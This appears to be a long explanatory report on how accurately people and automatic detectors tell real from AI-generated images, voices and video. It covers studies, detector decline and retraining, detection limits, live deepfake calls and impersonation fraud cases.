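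## How well can people still tell real media from synthetic media?

People who receive a photo, a voice message or a video usually have to judge for themselves whether it is real, and researchers have often tested how well they do it. In *As good as chance*, Diel and colleagues searched for studies up to October 2024 and combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The table shows average accuracy for each medium, with an interval in which the true average plausibly lies.

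| Medium | Average accuracy | Interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
| Still image | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Recorded voice | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| All four | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

People did slightly better with video and voice than with text, which is consistent with trusting harder-to-generate media more. But every interval includes the chance level of 50%, and the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong. Voice has the largest lead over text but the weakest evidence, because there are only eight results and they vary widely.

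People's higher accuracy on voice may also be partly due to the old generators used in the experiments. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) list three earlier voice experiments with accuracies of 70%, 73% and 80% in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, and note that none of them used the best commercial software.

Diel and colleagues also estimated that a person has only a 39% chance of recognising a deepfake, which is worse than guessing. Overall accuracy can still be above 50% if people tend to believe what they see. For example, a viewer who recognises 39% of the fakes and 72% of the real items gets 55.5% right overall when there are equal numbers of each.

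### The decline for images

Images show the decline most clearly. US adults recognise images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as synthetic about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*. The margin over chance has shrunk from 21 percentage points to 4. If people do equally well on real photographs, and half the images they see are synthetic, an image they call real is now real only 54% of the time.

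The survey company Conjointly has run a similar test on American consumers three times. *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* reports that they recognised 57% of real photographs and 56% of synthetic images in June 2023, and 51% and 48% in October 2024. In September 2025 they recognised 49% of real photographs and 52% of synthetic images, according to *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* The company used a different generator in 2025 than in 2024, and each test had only a dozen or so images, so small changes mean little. Consumers were already guessing by late 2024, so the test could not register any later improvement in generators.

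People scored higher on an online quiz from Microsoft. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 quiz takers and found that 62% were correct. According to TechSpot, each quiz drew 15 random images from stock photo libraries and various AI models, so the average mixes generators of different quality. The researchers warn, in a passage quoted in PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), that their results "likely overestimate" people's current ability because new generators appear so often.

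People scored far higher in another test of 2024 images than in Conjointly's test from the same year. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people on 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. People recognised 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the real ones, according to Kellogg Insight. The two tests used different generators and different subjects. Kamali and colleagues showed pictures of people, while Conjointly's set included a plate of sushi. Scores from different tests therefore cannot be combined to show a trend, and Das's comparison of older and newer models is better evidence of decline.

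Close-up faces are among the hardest images to judge. The Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes a test at the university with 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces. The researchers had removed faces with obvious flaws. Ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance, and the super-recognisers did slightly better than them.

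People may even find synthetic faces more convincing than real ones. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (November 2026) reports that 126 adults rated 80 faces, half of them synthetic, and on average rated the synthetic ones as more real. A viewer with this bias does worse than chance at telling the two apart. The bias was stronger in older adults. The researchers attribute it to generators producing something like an average of many faces, which looks familiar and attractive.

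### New video generators and cloned voices

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of about ten seconds, half of them synthetic. None of the participants had worked professionally with AI, computer graphics or video, and they could replay each clip as often as they liked. They got 60% right overall, but their success depended on how the designers had made the clip:

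- Image-to-video, in which a model animates a still picture: 79% recognised as synthetic.
- Outpainting, in which a model extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame: 49%.
- Text-to-video, in which a model makes the whole clip from a written description: 43%.

Participants recognised 64% of the real clips but mistook most of the text-to-video clips for real footage. The second result is worrying, but it comes from only six clips. The designers also used a different model for each technique, so text-to-video may have fooled viewers most often because they made those clips with Google's Veo 3, not because the technique is harder to spot.

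Viewers in the larger experiment by Xue and colleagues had a similar overall score of 62.5%. The researchers paired each synthetic clip with a real one on the same topic, so viewers could not do well just by learning which subjects tended to be synthetic. Some newer generators fool people more often. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reviewers recognised as fake only 40.7% of the fabricated crisis footage made with Seedance 2.0.

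For voices, Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 Americans and ran two experiments. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. A magician, who was paid $150, had used the same service to make the fake call in which Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January 2024 primary.

In one test, 300 listeners heard single clips and said whether each was real or synthetic. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and about one listener in five did no better than guessing on the clones. In the other test, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without having been told that some voices might be synthetic. The typical listener judged a clone and the person it copied to be the same speaker 83% of the time, compared with 100% for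 two real recordings of one person and 11% for two similar-sounding people.

The matching task is closer to a father hearing his daughter on the phone, because he asks himself whether the voice is hers, not whether a computer made it. He has the advantage of having known her voice for years, while the listeners were comparing strangers. Barrington and colleagues did not test whether this familiarity would protect him.

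*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners tended to judge voice clones as human. They did not rate synthetic voices as more real than human ones overall, but they found some clones more human than the people they copied.

A person who is good at spotting fakes in one medium may be poor at it in another. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people aged 18 to 30 judged 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them synthetic. Participants beat chance on both, but the researchers found no sign that those who did well on faces also did well on voices. Participants were more likely to be right about a face when they felt confident, but this was not true of voices. If someone asks for a phone call because a photo looks suspicious, their confidence about the voice may therefore be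 no guide to whether it is real.

### What raises and lowers the scores

Researchers and forgers both discard bad fakes. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look synthetic at first glance. Accuracy falls when the fakes are chosen even more carefully. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) tested 165 people on sets of 20 images that included hand-picked fakes from Midjourney, and they got 54% right. A test on unselected images would overstate how well people can spot a forger's fakes, because a forger can generate a hundred images and send the best one.

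People's accuracy varies far more from image to image than the averages suggest. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, it ranged from 32% to 100%. Joe Youngblood, a marketing consultant, showed 4,016 Americans real photographs beside synthetic ones and asked which were synthetic. About 80% chose correctly for a SpaceX rocket launch, but only 18% did for the Eiffel Tower. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so something about the real photograph of the Eiffel Tower must have looked wrong to them.

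How well people spot fakes also depends on what the picture shows. Kamali and colleagues sorted their images into portraits, full figures, posed groups and candid groups, and people found fakes easier to spot in the more complex scenes. A candid group has more hands, shadows and interactions that the generator can get wrong. Roca and colleagues found that quiz-takers did best on human portraits and struggled with landscapes, perhaps because people are more familiar with how a hand should look than with where the rocks should be on a particular hillside. Participants in Sarfraz, Karim and Kim's experiment called about half of the real nature footage synthetic.

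Extra time helps when it gives people more to see or hear. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. Their clips averaged about five seconds, while the fake Biden call lasted 40 seconds. Replaying the same clip seems to help less. In an earlier voice experiment by Mai and colleagues, described in Nautilus, listeners who replayed clips did no better.

Hearing a voice for longer can also help a forger. When Barrington and colleagues asked listeners whether two clips came from the same person, they were more likely to say yes when the clips were longer. This analysis combined real pairs with pairs that included a clone. A long call may make a synthetic voice easier to notice, but only if the listener is thinking about that possibility.

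The video experiments by Xue and colleagues and by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim removed the sound, which viewers normally hear and which can help them tell real videos from fake ones. Barrington and colleagues cite a large experiment on fabricated political speeches in which people who could both see and hear the speeches were right at least 80% of the time, and people who could only hear them did worse. But the speakers were politicians whose voices and manner most of the audience knew well. Newer generators such as Veo 3 also produce lip-synced speech and background noise, so viewers can no longer count on missing or badly matched sound to reveal a fake.

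Knowing about fakes also makes people doubt real media. The table compares how often people correctly identified synthetic and real items in five of these tests. The 57% for synthetic clips in Sarfraz, Karim and Kim's experiment is the average across the three techniques.

| Test | Medium | Synthetic items recognised | Real items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | Images of people | 76% | 74% |
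| Conjointly, September 2025 | Images | 52% | 49% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 61% | 67% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video | 57% | 64% |
| Xue and colleagues | Silent video | 62% | 63% |

In every test, participants called at least a quarter of the real items synthetic. Those tested by Sarfraz and colleagues called 36% of the real clips and 57% of the synthetic ones synthetic, which is slightly less than half of all clips. This is a small lean towards believing what they saw, although Sarfraz and colleagues describe a bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic.

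Even so, mistakes about real footage add up when most footage is real. If one clip in 20 is synthetic and a viewer does as well as the participants in Xue and colleagues' experiment, more than nine in ten of the clips she flags as synthetic will be real. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports that some viewers suspected digital alteration in an unaltered video.

Laboratory tests probably exaggerate this suspicion, because researchers tell participants to look for fakes and usually make half the items synthetic. Ivory and colleagues point to a theory that people assume a message is genuine until something makes them suspicious. Outside the laboratory, viewers may therefore mistake fewer real clips for fakes, and also catch fewer fakes, than the table suggests.

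### Where people still beat software

People do much better on some fakes. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors, using 1,000 clips from an existing collection, mostly of well-lit people facing the camera, and 1,000 that volunteers filmed at home while doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet. Half of each set were deepfakes, and those in the home set were made with publicly available face-swapping tools.

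| | People | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Existing collection | 74.3% | 61.0% |
| Home videos | 78.4% | 53.7% |

This gives some support to Mosseri's idea that rough, unpolished footage deserves more trust. People did at least as well on shaky home videos as on cleaner ones, while the detectors performed close to chance. However, a face swap changes only part of a real recording, so viewers can look for flaws where the new face meets the old head. A text-to-video model generates the whole scene, and participants in Sarfraz, Karim and Kim's experiment did much worse on such clips. People's advantage over detectors may also depend on the face being easy to see. Before the main face-swap experiment, the researchers made a deepfake of a US judge chopping wood, at his request, and both people and detectors had difficulty recognising it as fake.

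Combining several people's judgements raised accuracy further, to 89.0% on the existing collection and 92.8% on the home videos. Each clip had about six raters, and the researchers averaged their ratings, giving more weight to people who had done well on other clips. Five people voting independently, each with the average individual accuracy, would get 88.9% and 92.9%, so the raters seem to have made their mistakes largely independently.

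A family or a newsroom could use the same method by asking several people to judge a clip before anyone shares an opinion. The method works only if different clips fool different people. It would have failed on the Eiffel Tower picture, which fooled most people, and a forger can test fakes on an audience first and choose the ones most people believe.

Adding the detectors' ratings raised accuracy to 94.1% on the existing collection but did not help on the home videos. People mostly erred by accepting deepfakes as real, while detectors mostly erred by flagging real clips as fake.

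### Does training help?

Pooled evidence suggests that people detect synthetic media better with help. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% across 15 results where researchers tried to improve performance, with an interval of 55.2% to 74.5%, entirely above chance. The average covers training with feedback, AI advice, and caricatures, which exaggerate a fake's distortions until people can see them. AI advice and caricatures help only while the viewer has the software, so the average does not show how much people can learn to do alone.

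Training people to spot synthetic faces has had mixed results. Pal (2026), in *What happens when AI detectors fail?*, reports researchers' view that structured training can dramatically improve this ability. But Ivory and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe some training that made people more sceptical of all faces without making them more accurate. People trained this way would catch more fakes but also mistake more real faces for synthetic ones.

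A short structured lesson helped 32 intelligence analysts judge a varied set of images. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 15.4 points. Most of the gain came from mistaking fewer real photographs for synthetic ones, as they recognised real photographs about 14 points more often after the lesson.

Teaching people to recognize fake voices seems harder. In the experiment by Mai and colleagues, listeners who first heard examples of fake voices improved their accuracy by less than four percentage points. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but left them no better at identifying it. The researchers see this as a reason to develop training that teaches people to use the differences their brains already register.

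There is little evidence on how long these gains last or whether they carry over to new generators. Sarfraz and colleagues list this among the questions that need long-term studies. The answer probably depends on what people learn. Researchers at the Australian National University attribute much of their participants' misplaced confidence to looking for flaws that early synthetic faces had and newer ones lack. Someone who learned in 2023 to look for extra fingers may now trust an image more because the hands are correct. Learning not to treat every odd shadow as a sign of fakery should stay useful for longer, because real cameras will keep producing odd shadows.

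## How quickly do automatic detectors lose accuracy?

Detection software can pick up traces that no person would notice, and a platform can run it on every upload. Mosseri predicted that platforms would still get worse at spotting synthetic content as it improved. Tests on several years of images and videos mostly support his prediction when nobody updates the detector, but suggest that regular updates can recover much of the lost accuracy.

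### How a detector learns

Developers train a detector on labelled real and synthetic examples, and it learns whatever differences separate the two groups. Many image generators, for example, work on a compressed version of a picture and expand it in a final step, which leaves a faint pattern in neighbouring pixels. A detector that relies on this pattern can recognise images from dozens of such generators and still fail on one that works differently.

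*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that a detector from the company BitMind was right at least 99% of the time on 18 of 21 image generators, but only 68% of the time on Hourglass. The cause may be that Hourglass produces pixels directly, but Miyachi and Uys are not certain, because the detector did well on another generator with a related design.

Detectors can also learn accidental patterns in their training data. Skyra, a multimodal model fine-tuned to recognise synthetic video, receives the time of each frame along with the picture. Liang and colleagues found that it caught 34% of one generator's clips when the clips varied in length, but 96% when the same generator made them all about five seconds long. When they replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's average accuracy across nine generators fell from 68.5%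 to 54.4%. Skyra probably learned this shortcut because, in a data set its developers had released, whether a clip ended at exactly five seconds was linked to whether it was real or synthetic.

A new generator may lack the traces that older generators left, or leave different ones. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) compares the problem to malware detection, where new kinds of malware appear after a classifier is in use. The detector has no labelled examples from future generators, so the main danger is that it classifies their output as human work.

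### Measuring a detector with AUC

Most detectors give each file a score for how suspicious it looks, and the user picks a threshold above which to flag it. A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a random fake higher than a random real item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three fakes scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three real clips scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one fake and one real clip (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

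AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, but users have to choose one. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three fakes and flags no real clips, while 0.25 catches all three and flags one real clip. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to give real clips higher suspicion scores than fakes, usually because the traces it learned to treat as signs of a fake are now more common in real clips.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

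For years, detectors did very well on academic collections of fakes. But according to Miyachi and Uys, the AUC of leading open-source detectors was 45 to 50% lower on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes shared on social media during 2024, than on academic collections. The best of these detectors, used as published, reached an AUC of 0.56 on images and 0.63 on video, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial detectors.

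Part of that gap came from the detectors' training settings rather than from new generators. The benchmark's creators further trained three open-source detectors on its images, which then reached 61 to 69% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best commercial detector. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) chose the training settings for one of the three approaches more carefully and reached 81%.

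The fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were newer than those in the academic collections, but people had also compressed, cropped and reposted them, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy came from the passage of time.

### Detectors on images from X, 2023 to 2025

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives a better measure, because it tests the same detectors on images from one platform, the social network X, over three years. X's Community Notes lets users write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. The study's data set, CONVEX, contains more than 150,000 posts with notes about images or videos. The researchers used keywords in the notes and Gemma 3, Google's open general-purpose model, to sort the posts into real media with a false caption, edited media and AI-generated media. When they checked 600 posts by hand,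 they agreed with 87 to 95% of the labels, depending on the category.

The test ran three specialised detectors and three general-purpose models, without further training, on all 10,866 images labelled as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025 and the same number of real images with false captions. It compared results by six-month period. The table shows the reported results for the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025.

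| Detector | Type | Fakes caught, early 2023 | Fakes caught, late 2025 | Accuracy, early 2023 | Accuracy, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialised | 74.69% | 39.34% | 74.16% | 54.04% |
| B-Free | Specialised | 70.66% | 41.73% | no figure | no figure |
| Gemma 3 | General-purpose | 82.15% | 62.22% | 75.44% | 65.38% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General-purpose | 61.12% | 45.67% | no figure | no figure |

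In about two and a half years, RINE's accuracy fell from 24 percentage points above chance to 4, and Gemma 3's fell from 25 to 15. Nearly all of the loss came from missed fakes. Both detectors wrongly flagged about 31% of real images over the whole period, and that rate changed little. By late 2025, RINE was therefore only slightly more likely to flag a synthetic image than a real one.

The comparison between the two is less certain than the decline itself. Gemma 3 helped label the images, which may have inflated its scores. Chrysidis and colleagues also point out that the general-purpose models may have seen some of the older images in training. The test included only images that had received a note, so it left out fakes that nobody questioned, which are probably harder to detect.

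Specialised detectors and general-purpose models made different mistakes. All three specialised detectors missed a clean synthetic picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, while the general-purpose models classified it as fake, perhaps because the scene was implausible. The specialised detectors caught a synthetic picture of Joe Biden in an ordinary setting that the general-purpose models missed. Using both kinds together might therefore slow the loss of accuracy, though the study did not test combinations.

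Most of the misleading posts contained no synthetic media. Real media with a false caption made up 60.2% of the image posts and 75.6% of the video posts, while AI-generated media made up 16.3% and 12.8%. A perfect detector would correctly label an old photograph of a flood as real, which a viewer might take as support for the false claim that the flood happened yesterday. The number of AI-generated posts is growing, though, and they attract more attention. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the 1% of image posts with the most reactions as among image posts overall.

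People who write Community Notes often link to replies from Grok, X's own chatbot, as evidence that an image is synthetic. In the test, Grok 4.1 Fast caught 52% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 21% of the real ones, so a note that relies on its output alone is weak evidence.

### Detectors on recent video

Older detectors do about as well as chance, an AUC of 0.5, on video from recent generators. For an August 2026 study, Liang and colleagues gave nine generators the first frame and a written description of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. The generators made 16,056 synthetic versions. Seven older detectors had scored AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier benchmarks. On the crisis clips, their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator.

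Liang and colleagues then varied how much real footage one generator, Wan2.2, had to work from. They compared the older detectors with five configurations of multimodal models fine-tuned (trained further) to spot synthetic video.

| What the generator received | Fakes caught by fine-tuned models | Average AUC of older detectors |
|---|---|---|
| A description only | 70.5% | 0.334 |
| A description and the first real frame | 42.7% | 0.509 |
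| A description and the first and last real frames | 28.3% | 0.446 |

A forger who starts from a real photograph of a burning building can therefore fool the fine-tuned models more often than one who only types a description. Real frames probably supply natural texture and lighting that the generator would otherwise have to produce. The older detectors' accuracy does not decline steadily in this way, but on average it was never better than guessing.

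The 70.5% figure makes the fine-tuned models look more useful than they are. The two configurations that caught the most clips made from a description, 95% and 97%, also called about half of the real clips fake. BusterX++, a different fine-tuned model, rarely called real clips fake but caught only 27% of the clips made from a description.

Ordinary sharing made detection even harder. *GlobalForge* (2026) explains that many image detectors rely on small local traces, which compression and resizing can destroy. To imitate social media sharing, Liang and colleagues re-encoded a sample of the crisis clips, halved their resolution, cut the frame rate and added a news-style badge. The fine-tuned models' catch rate fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips cut it from 29.9% to 14.0%, although a badge is not evidence of whether the footage is real.

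Twenty human reviewers did better than most of the software. They could answer "real", "synthetic" or "uncertain", and they recognised 60.3% of the synthetic clips and 71.9% of the real ones. They wrongly called 22.8% of the real clips synthetic. They recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators but 52.9% of those from commercial ones. People and software often failed on the same clips. For 633 of the synthetic clips, all five reviewers who saw the clip judged it real. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the study, recognised 34% of these as synthetic, compared with 50% of a similar mix of clips from the full set.

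*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested nine detectors on synthetic clips of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier collection of face swaps and similar fakes. Student volunteers recognised 52.6% of the synthetic clips. But software can still find traces that people miss. The generator that fooled the students most, a version of LTX 2.3 that animates a real frame, was one of the easier ones for software to detect. The students called only 25% of its clips fake, about the same share as for real clips, while three detectors reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the generator's clips.

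### How much a flag is worth

Like human viewers, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clips are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips:

- It flags 18 of the 20 fakes.
- It flags 98 of the 980 real clips.
- Of its 116 flags, 18 are right, or about 16%.

A flag in this example raises the chance that a clip is fake from 2% to 16%, which is a reason to check the clip but not to delete it. Only two of the 884 clips that pass are fake. A platform with a million such clips a day would have to check 116,000 flagged clips, so it would probably raise the threshold to cut false alarms.

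A higher threshold also lets more fakes through. When Miyachi and Uys set BitMind's detector to flag only 1% of real items in Deepfake-Eval-2024, it caught 58% of the synthetic images and 24% of the synthetic videos. Among the same 1,000 clips, the video detector would flag about 15, of which about five would be fake, and it would miss the other 15 fakes. The seven older detectors in the crisis study did worse. Set to flag 5% of real clips, they caught an average of 4.4% of the fakes from commercial generators, slightly less than flagging 5% of all clips at random would have caught.

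### Keeping a detector up to date

Developers usually try to keep detectors accurate by continually retraining them with added examples from new generators. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) simulated this with small detectors and six data sets, used in order of release from 2018 to 2024. Updating a detector step by step took about 1/155 of the computing time needed to retrain it from scratch on all the data.

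The updates did little to prepare the detectors for later data sets, on which average AUC stayed between about 0.47 and 0.57 whatever method the researchers used. The best result on the next data set was 0.594, and the margin over chance (0.5) shrank to about 54% of its previous value with each further step. After three further steps, the AUC would be about 0.515. The 54% is a poor guide to how fast a modern detector loses accuracy, because the steps cover unequal periods of time, some involve large changes, such as from swapped faces to whole synthetic images, and bigger models might transfer better.

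Retraining can also make a detector worse at recognising older fakes, which *DECODE* (2026) calls forgetting. Fontana and colleagues reduced it by mixing some old examples into each update and limiting changes to the parts of the model that mattered most for earlier data. With these safeguards, one detector's average AUC on data sets it had already seen was 0.86, compared with 0.70 without them.

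Retraining a detector on clips from one generator can improve its performance on another, but the benefit depends on which generator supplies the training clips. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open-source generator, and its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, although it had seen no Veo clips. Training on Wan 2.2 barely changed the average AUC, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it. Fontana and colleagues conclude that each generator leaves its own signature and that what a detector learns from one does not transfer to another. The Veo result is evidence against the strong form of this claim.

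A detector's accuracy on new generators depends on its design as well as on fresh training data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces a detector with an average AUC of 0.934 on 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. RINE reached 0.837 when retrained on the same images as the new detector. That is far better than its near-chance performance on images from X in late 2025, though the two tests used different images.

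BitMind has tried to retrain its detector continuously by running a competition. Some participants earn money by making fakes that current detectors miss, and others by submitting better detectors, which the company uses to build its product. Miyachi and Uys compared three versions of the product on images and videos from generators that the first version had not been trained on.

| Version | AUC on images | AUC on video |
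|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The later versions had trained on other output from these generators, so the table shows how quickly updates improve detection of known generators, not how well the detector works on unfamiliar ones. In a separate test, the April version caught 92% of images and 80% of videos that participants made more than two months after its release. Its catch rate barely changed over the three-week test, but the test included no real media, so it could not measure false alarms. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, and much of their evidence comes from testing their own product.

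A detector's age matters because new generators tend to differ from those it was trained on, some much more than others. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested a detector trained on face swaps against 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. The detector had an AUC of 0.94 on BlendFace, a 2023 face-swapping tool, but only 0.43 on PixArt, a tool also from 2023 that generates whole images. It also failed on Wav2Lip, a 2019 lip-syncing tool, with an AUC of 0.47.

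Biswas mainly studied whether the detector's scores were reliable, meaning that 90% of clips scored as 90% likely to be fake are fake. The scores were least reliable for generators on which the detector had a low AUC. Once Biswas accounted for AUC, release date had no significant effect, though with only 21 generators the study could have missed a moderate one. The result suggests that developers should update a detector when it starts failing on the fakes in circulation, rather than on a fixed schedule.

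Developers may not notice the failure, because new fakes arrive without labels. Biswas found that uncertainty in the detector's scores across a batch of files was a possible warning sign. Greater uncertainty identified the generators with unreliable scores almost perfectly for one detector, but it tracked AUC only weakly for another.

### Is there a limit to detection?

Retraining can help a detector only if synthetic images still contain traces that distinguish them from real ones. If the two became statistically identical, no detector could do better than guessing. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart they are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If 30% of synthetic images and 10% of real images contain a certain trace, a detector that looks for this trace has a catch rate 20 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. TV is the largest such gap that any test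 could achieve.

This limits the AUC of every detector. If a detector flags a fraction x of real images, it can catch at most x + TV of the fakes, and never more than all of them. AUC is the catch rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the best case gives:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, and a detector that flagged 10% of real images could catch at most 30% of fakes. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues published this bound in 2023, in work on detecting synthetic text.

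Current failures don't show that video has reached such a limit. After retraining, the detector in the DF26 study reached an AUC of 0.956 on Veo 3.1. By the formula, that requires a TV of at least 0.7. The clips therefore still differed greatly from the real ones, and the original detector had relied on the wrong traces. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers collected the real clips, and a forger's clip might not share it.

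Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that more material from the same source raises the ceiling on detector accuracy, as long as the total variation distance (TV) is above zero. Suppose a trace appears in 60% of synthetic clips and 40% of real ones. Flagging every clip with the trace would catch 60% of fakes and wrongly flag 40% of real clips. If an account has posted 25 clips, all synthetic or all real, a platform could instead flag the account when at least 13 show the trace. That would catch 85% of synthetic accounts and wrongly flag 15% of real ones. With 101 clips and a simple majority, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

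The method needs independent clips. Frames from one video share a scene, so extra frames add less evidence than extra clips. The method also cannot help with a single short message.

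## Does live or in-person contact hold out longer?

Someone who has to judge one short message can ask the sender for a live call. A forger making a recorded clip can take days, choose every word and discard failed attempts. On a live call, he has to produce each sound and frame in a fraction of a second and respond to requests he did not foresee, and the recipient sees his first attempt, including its flaws.

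The last restriction offers substantial protection. Suppose a generator produces a visible flaw in one out of every ten 10-second stretches of video. A forger who needs a 10-second clip can discard a flawed one and try again. On a live call, his chance of avoiding a visible flaw is 73% over 30 seconds but only about one in 550 over 10 minutes, so a suspicious recipient benefits from keeping him talking. A better generator weakens this protection. With a flaw in one stretch out of 1,000, the forger gets through the 10-minute call without a flaw 94% of the time.

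### What software can now do live

Most live voice fakes use voice conversion, in which a person speaks and software changes their voice into someone else's while keeping the words. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, puts the delay of real-time systems at 24 to 71 milliseconds and regards 50 as low enough for conversation. The system described in *Zero-VC* (2026) converts speech in 20-millisecond slices without using the audio that follows. A server's ordinary processor can convert each slice in little more than one millisecond.

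Live face swapping was possible by 2023, when *Deepfake CAPTCHA* reported a realistic swap at 35 frames a second, with negligible distortion as long as the face stayed towards the camera. Newer systems use large video models, which keep successive frames more consistent but used to be far too slow for live use. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026), Luo, Liang and colleagues measured an earlier model of this kind at about 1.3 frames a second. Their own model produces 20 on one consumer graphics card and remains stable for videos of up to 10 minutes.

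Replacing face and voice together in a single model is still too slow for conversation. *UniSwap* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.6 frames a second on a data-centre chip for a model trained on video at 25 frames a second, so each second of footage takes about 1.8 seconds to make. The model also works in blocks of about a second, so the other person would notice a lag even on faster hardware. A forger can run separate voice and face software instead, but then nothing keeps the lips in sync with the sound.

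The need to generate a fake in real time no longer protects phone calls, and it protects video calls only a little. Unscripted questions protect less than they appear to because a human impostor can answer them himself, though he may not know what the real person would know. It is still harder to fake unscripted physical actions and to get everything right the first time.

### Frauds that used live calls

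The best-known case is the fraud against Arup, a British engineering and design firm. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, inviting him to a video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reports that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Police received a report on 29 January 2024, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

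The employee had doubted the message until the call convinced him, so moving to a harder-to-generate medium made him less safe. It is less clear whether the call used live generation. According to the trade magazine Construction Management, police said the fraudsters had created the other participants from past video conferences. That description fits footage prepared in advance as well as faces generated during the call.

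On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million between 2024 and 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that the group is accused of imitating the voices or images of executives and of lawyers at major firms. Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom, and the United States has requested their extradition. No court has yet tested the charges.

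One email in the indictment shows that such a fraud may depend little on the fake itself. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the email, which was sent in October 2024 to an employee of a New York investment bank and written as if by the chief executive. It came with a nondisclosure agreement, which gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues, and the name of an outside lawyer he could call instead.

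The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (April 2026) gives national figures based on complaints from the public. It was the first of these reports to count AI-related complaints separately, so it cannot show a trend in them. The table gives the total and the categories closest to live impersonation, with investment fraud for comparison.

| Type of complaint | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
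|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
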